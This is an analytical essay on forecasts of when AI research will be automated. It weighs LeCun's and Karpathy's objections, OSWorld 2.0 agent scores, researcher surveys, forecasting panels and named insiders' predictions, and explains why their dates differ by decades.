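*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, calls text "a lossy compression of reality". People write down only some of what they know about the world, so a model that learns from text misses much of the physics, geometry and causality behind it. Good text is also running out, while the supply of video is enormous.

Their experiments support part of this argument. A network trained on text and video predicted text as well as one trained on text alone. It also learned to predict what a moving camera would see next, mostly from ordinary video rather than navigation data. Vision needed far more data than language did, so the benefits of video may take longer to appear. But the network was a transformer that predicted text one token at a time, so the experiments are much weaker evidence that companies have to abandon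 today's architecture than that they should add video to it.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away because AI agents lacked several abilities, including continual learning and competent computer use. Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A new engineer, for example, gradually learns which of a company's tests give false alarms and which colleague understands the data pipeline. A language model's parameters, by contrast, stay fixed after training, so each new session starts with the same knowledge as the last.

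Neither argument was specifically about automating AI research, which is mostly code, text and computer use. An AI could design a better training run without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's argument matters much more for forecasts that require physical skills, as Metaculus' stricter definition of general AI does. If language models can automate AI research, they can also search for the architecture that LeCun thinks is missing, so that architecture could come after automation.

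That reply is strong for engineering and weaker for choosing research directions. Experts rejected the NeurIPS results of agents that had no trouble with the code. If language models can't learn what it takes to judge an unfamiliar idea, they won't find the missing architecture.

Karpathy's objection applies to AI research more directly, because research projects last for months. Developers have partly worked around the problem with notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes when its working memory fills up and search earlier material. Better memory can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar game-like environments when it could carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also observed the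 model work out each game's rules and record them in its own shorthand, which counts against the view that language models can't build models of an unfamiliar world. However, the games are much simpler than the physical world, and keeping good notes within one game is not the same as having months of experience.

### Computer use on OSWorld 2.0

Computer use, another ability on Karpathy's list, has improved quickly. When the OSWorld test of short desktop tasks launched, the best model scored 12.24% and people scored over 72%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5% on a revised version of the test.

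XLANG Lab then made a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email changes the task halfway through.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and *RSIAgent* (2026) gives formulas for two ways to combine them. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task, while the binary score is the percentage of tasks on which it earns full credit. An agent that completes 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints but misses the new email gets 96% for that task on the partial measure and 0% on the binary one.

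| Model | Run by | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | XLANG Lab, offline tasks only | Not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not given | 72.6% |

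The table shows rapid progress, but its exact size is uncertain. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort without explaining the difference. The higher one, 44.33%, matches 43 successes out of 97 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of the full 108. If that run left out 11 tasks and the model would have failed them all, its binary score on the full set would be about 40%. OpenAI published both offline results, which cover only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. The tracker Steel.dev also lists 77.9% partial and 41.7% binary for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and the grading for that run.

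The binary score is usually more relevant for automation, because someone has to find and fix whatever the agent missed. Partial scores still show whether failures are getting smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete, and Claude Opus 5 earned between 54% and 60%.

The reasons agents failed support Karpathy more than their scores do. XLANG Lab found that agents could operate the software and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their mistakes, and they completed almost nothing on the longest tasks. A research agent with these habits could waste weeks of computing time. However, the binary score rose by at least half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and no one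 has reported that Anthropic changed the basic architecture.

### Observations that would settle it

A company could test Karpathy's claim by having an agent work on the same codebase for three months without retraining, then comparing its success on similar tasks in the first and last weeks. People improve a great deal in that time. If the agent kept good notes but didn't improve, this would suggest that AI research needs a kind of learning that current models lack. A large improvement would suggest that notes are enough. A weaker test is whether binary scores on the longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 rise along with the average.

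The most useful test of LeCun's claim would compare two models trained with equal compute, one mostly on text and the other with a large share of video. The claim would gain support if the video model were better at choosing AI experiments, and not only at spatial puzzles, or if language models kept improving on scored tasks while experts kept rejecting their open-ended research. The strongest evidence against it would be a language model inventing an architecture that beat the transformer in a full-scale training run.

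## What surveys, forecasting panels and insiders say

AI researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take a fundamental breakthrough. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought a breakthrough was needed, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

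Cybernews also asked when AI would improve itself, meaning that a system helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of the 103 respondents, 26.2% said this capability already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never come. Among those who chose one of these answers, about 56% thought the capability already existed or would exist by late 2028.

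The wording covers very different events. An AI that "helps" could write most of the code for its successor while people run the project. That would explain why a quarter of the researchers thought self-improvement had arrived, although Anthropic had found no measured part of its research at level 5. The sample is also small, at 103 people, so the larger percentages would have a margin of error of eight to ten points even if Cybernews had picked the sample at random.

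### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. It collected answers for the survey's fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

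*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how analysts turn survey answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. One way to combine the curves is to average the probabilities for each year. If three people give 80%, 50% and 5% for 2040, the average is 45%, so the group's 50% date falls after 2040 even though the middle person's 50% date is 2040.

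Respondents can answer a question about occupations instead of tasks. The table shows the 50% dates for both. The occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 come from Sarma and colleagues, and the others from Portfolio.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for occupations by saying that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts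 is unsure why the gap is so large and thinks the definitions and wording account for part of it. People may also give later dates for occupations because picturing a whole job reminds them of parts that a list of tasks leaves out.

Forecasts of AI R&D automation also depend on whether the question is about tasks or whole jobs. Someone might expect AI to do 99% of research tasks by 2030 but not to replace a researcher until much later. AI Impacts asks specifically about the occupation of AI researcher. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, notes that predictions for automating all of an AI researcher's tasks ranged from years to centuries.

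The 2024 answers are also old. Respondents gave them two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a time horizon of one hour. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026. This is only an illustration, because the rate has been uneven. The date moved two years between 2016 and 2022, and 12 in the following year. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

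### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

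The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. With a roughly 80% chance of that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the median without this assumption would be later than 2050. Panelists also have to predict when their colleagues will agree that AGI has arrived, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 and five years of argument about it should answer 2040.

The definition matters more for AI research, because FRI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could run all of a frontier company's research and still be worse than the best diplomats or psychotherapists. A forecaster can accept the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI and still expect automated AI research 20 years earlier.

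METR and FRI asked directly about research feedback in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes one version of the question: if AI matches top human researchers on various AI R&D tasks by 2027, how likely is progress to then become more than three times as fast? At that pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. When asked about six years of progress happening in two, the experts gave a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%.

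Because so few people answered, one or two different answers could have noticeably changed either figure. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast makes a threefold speedup seem more plausible than it did in 2025. But the estimate covers only one company, and it doesn't show that progress will go on to reach three times its earlier pace.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and be scored on accuracy, give much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The weaker milestone requires one system to pass several set tests, including a school-level maths exam and an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car. Neither requires the system to do AI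 research, so either could be reached before or after AI research is automated.

Sarma and colleagues found that expert forecasts of when AGI would arrive had shifted substantially over five years, from around mid-century towards the near term. By early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power both fell in the 2030s.

### What researchers said in interviews

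Owen interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the next five years. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of those researchers' current work. Four expected AI assistants to become more useful but fully automate few tasks. The other two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

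All eight agreed that engineering would be automated first. They said that forming hypotheses is vital but fairly quick, while writing and debugging code takes up much of a project. Owen showed them two sample tests, one on changing part of a model's design and measuring the result, and the other on finding a timing fault in code for graphics chips. Six thought that an AI able to pass such tests would automate a substantial share of their working hours. Six also doubted that AI would reach that level soon.

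The two optimists now look closest to being right about capability, given GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's debugging test. The pessimist's upper limit on productivity gains is harder to dismiss, because METR's second trial found gains below that limit and the reports of much larger gains come from unreliable staff polls.

One of Owen's participants described a problem that better coding doesn't solve. When an agent tests a new architecture and reports that it doesn't work, the researcher has to work out whether the idea failed or the agent made a mistake. If checking takes as long as running the experiment by hand, the agent has saved the researcher no time.

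In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from coming up with ideas, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

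They disagreed about how AI would get from coding to research. Most frontier company researchers thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. Some of this disagreement is narrower than it sounds. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the whole field, but expected AI to find much more efficient pretraining methods within a year or two. Such methods could speed up progress a great deal even if AI never produced an idea as important as the transformer.

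Participants in 16 interviews raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. They mentioned computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. These counts are approximate, because one researcher developed the themes alone and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The sample can't show how common each view is, since many participants came through recommendations and most people invited did not take part.

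### Forecasts from named people

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He did not expect one in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate the process with a smaller model within a year or two. The Decoder reported that he put the chance by 2027 at about 30%.

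Clark co-founded Anthropic but based his forecast mainly on public evidence, much of it from benchmarks.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, fixing real software problems | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CORE-Bench, reproducing results from a paper's code | About 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| MLE-Bench, data-science competitions | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |

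On PostTrainBench, the best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the versions that human researchers had made scored 51%.

Clark argues that AI can make considerable progress in research without original ideas, because most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He thinks AI can already automate much or perhaps all of the engineering, but he is less sure about its creativity. When mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems, they got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting.

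The evidence on creativity has improved since then. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner says that OpenAI's internal models recently took a few hours to solve several maths problems that had been open for decades. But people had already chosen the problems, and mathematicians can check the proofs. Clark's benchmarks also have clear scores, so both are weak evidence that AI can choose a research direction.

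In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the same date was just under 30%, about half of Clark's. Both men had seen similar progress, so they differ mostly on how far success at checkable work will carry over to the rest of research.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed, and the company can decide what counts as success. It announced its AI research intern on schedule, although people still had to intervene often. The target is still weak evidence for an early date because OpenAI will direct money and staff towards meeting it. Clark mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research.

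Earlier in 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected AI research to reach what she calls adequacy around 2028 and parity around 2030. By November she sounded more alarmed. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" indicates that she was describing a simple extrapolation, not her median forecast. She also called for better and much more concrete evidence.

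Other insiders give dates just as early. Turner said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One*. Neither statement gives a probability or a date for automated AI research, so forecasters can't use either one directly.

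Some people still expect slower progress. Mother Jones found that even people in AI safety generally think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Tadepalli, who accepts much of METR's evidence, doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) describes academic researchers as even more cautious about speculation, partly because earlier generations damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. But it notes that researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. A sceptic can still doubt that an AI with all those abilities could do a researcher's job, though that doubt is harder to test than a prediction about one task.

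### Why the dates are decades apart

| Source | Asked or stated | What AI has to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | All AI R&D | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
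| Clark | May 2026 | Build its own successor | At least 60% by end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | Pass several set tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including a physical one | Median October 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Improve itself with little human help | 48% said now or within two years |

Differences in definition explain much of the spread in forecasts. On Metaculus, the median forecasts for two definitions of general AI are four years apart in the same month. In the AI Impacts survey, replacing "tasks" with "occupations" adds 56 years to the forecast. Much of the apparent disagreement between Clark and the FRI panel could disappear if they answered the same question, because Clark is predicting the automation of one field and the panel is predicting the automation of all office work. Definitions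 can't explain the difference between Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts, because their milestones are nearly the same.

When a forecast was made matters most for forecasts from 2026, when some people changed their minds twice. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, to around 2030, because progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. By November he believed the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes an even faster change in Andrej Karpathy's tone, from dismissing AI agents in October 2025 to writing two months later, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The FRI panel answered months before Anthropic published its automation index or METR published its estimate.

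People have incentives both to exaggerate and to play down the prospect of rapid progress. Some of Field and colleagues' participants pointed out that frontier companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. One PhD student said that people in universities who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Money can't fully explain early dates, since Coxon left the industry and still gives one. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and those most alarmed by it are more likely to leave and speak to newspapers, so insiders' public statements over-represent early dates.

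Access to internal data probably explains some of the remaining difference. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched one objection after another fail. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration until they saw Anthropic's records. Outsiders may also have less access in future, because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for internal use. Insiders could still be wrong, though, because people inside one company see the same evidence and may all misread it in the same way.

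### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have recently underestimated progress on benchmarks. On one coding benchmark, their median forecast was 14%, but AI reached 33%. FRI has concluded from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Insiders have also underestimated the pace of progress. A frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that a 40-hour time horizon was perhaps five doublings away and assumed four months for each, which implied spring 2027. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon in September 2026, more than half a year earlier. Older surveys did better on some near-term tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers collectively gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Agents were already doing that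 on PostTrainBench in early 2026, though less well than people.

The most famous mistaken predictions expected progress too soon, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years, and I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. These were leading researchers, and Minsky and Simon helped found the field. But the archive collects only predictions that failed or remain open, so it can't show how often leading researchers are right.

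Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 from people who expected machines to match humans at all tasks by 2030 with forecasts from people who expected that later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

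Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, argues that science reaches conclusions slowly because it accepts only certain kinds of evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before scientists came close to a consensus. His example is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because most researchers disagree with it. It doesn't help identify which minority forecasts are right, though, since Minsky was also a distinguished scientist when he departed from the consensus in 1970, and his forecast was wrong.
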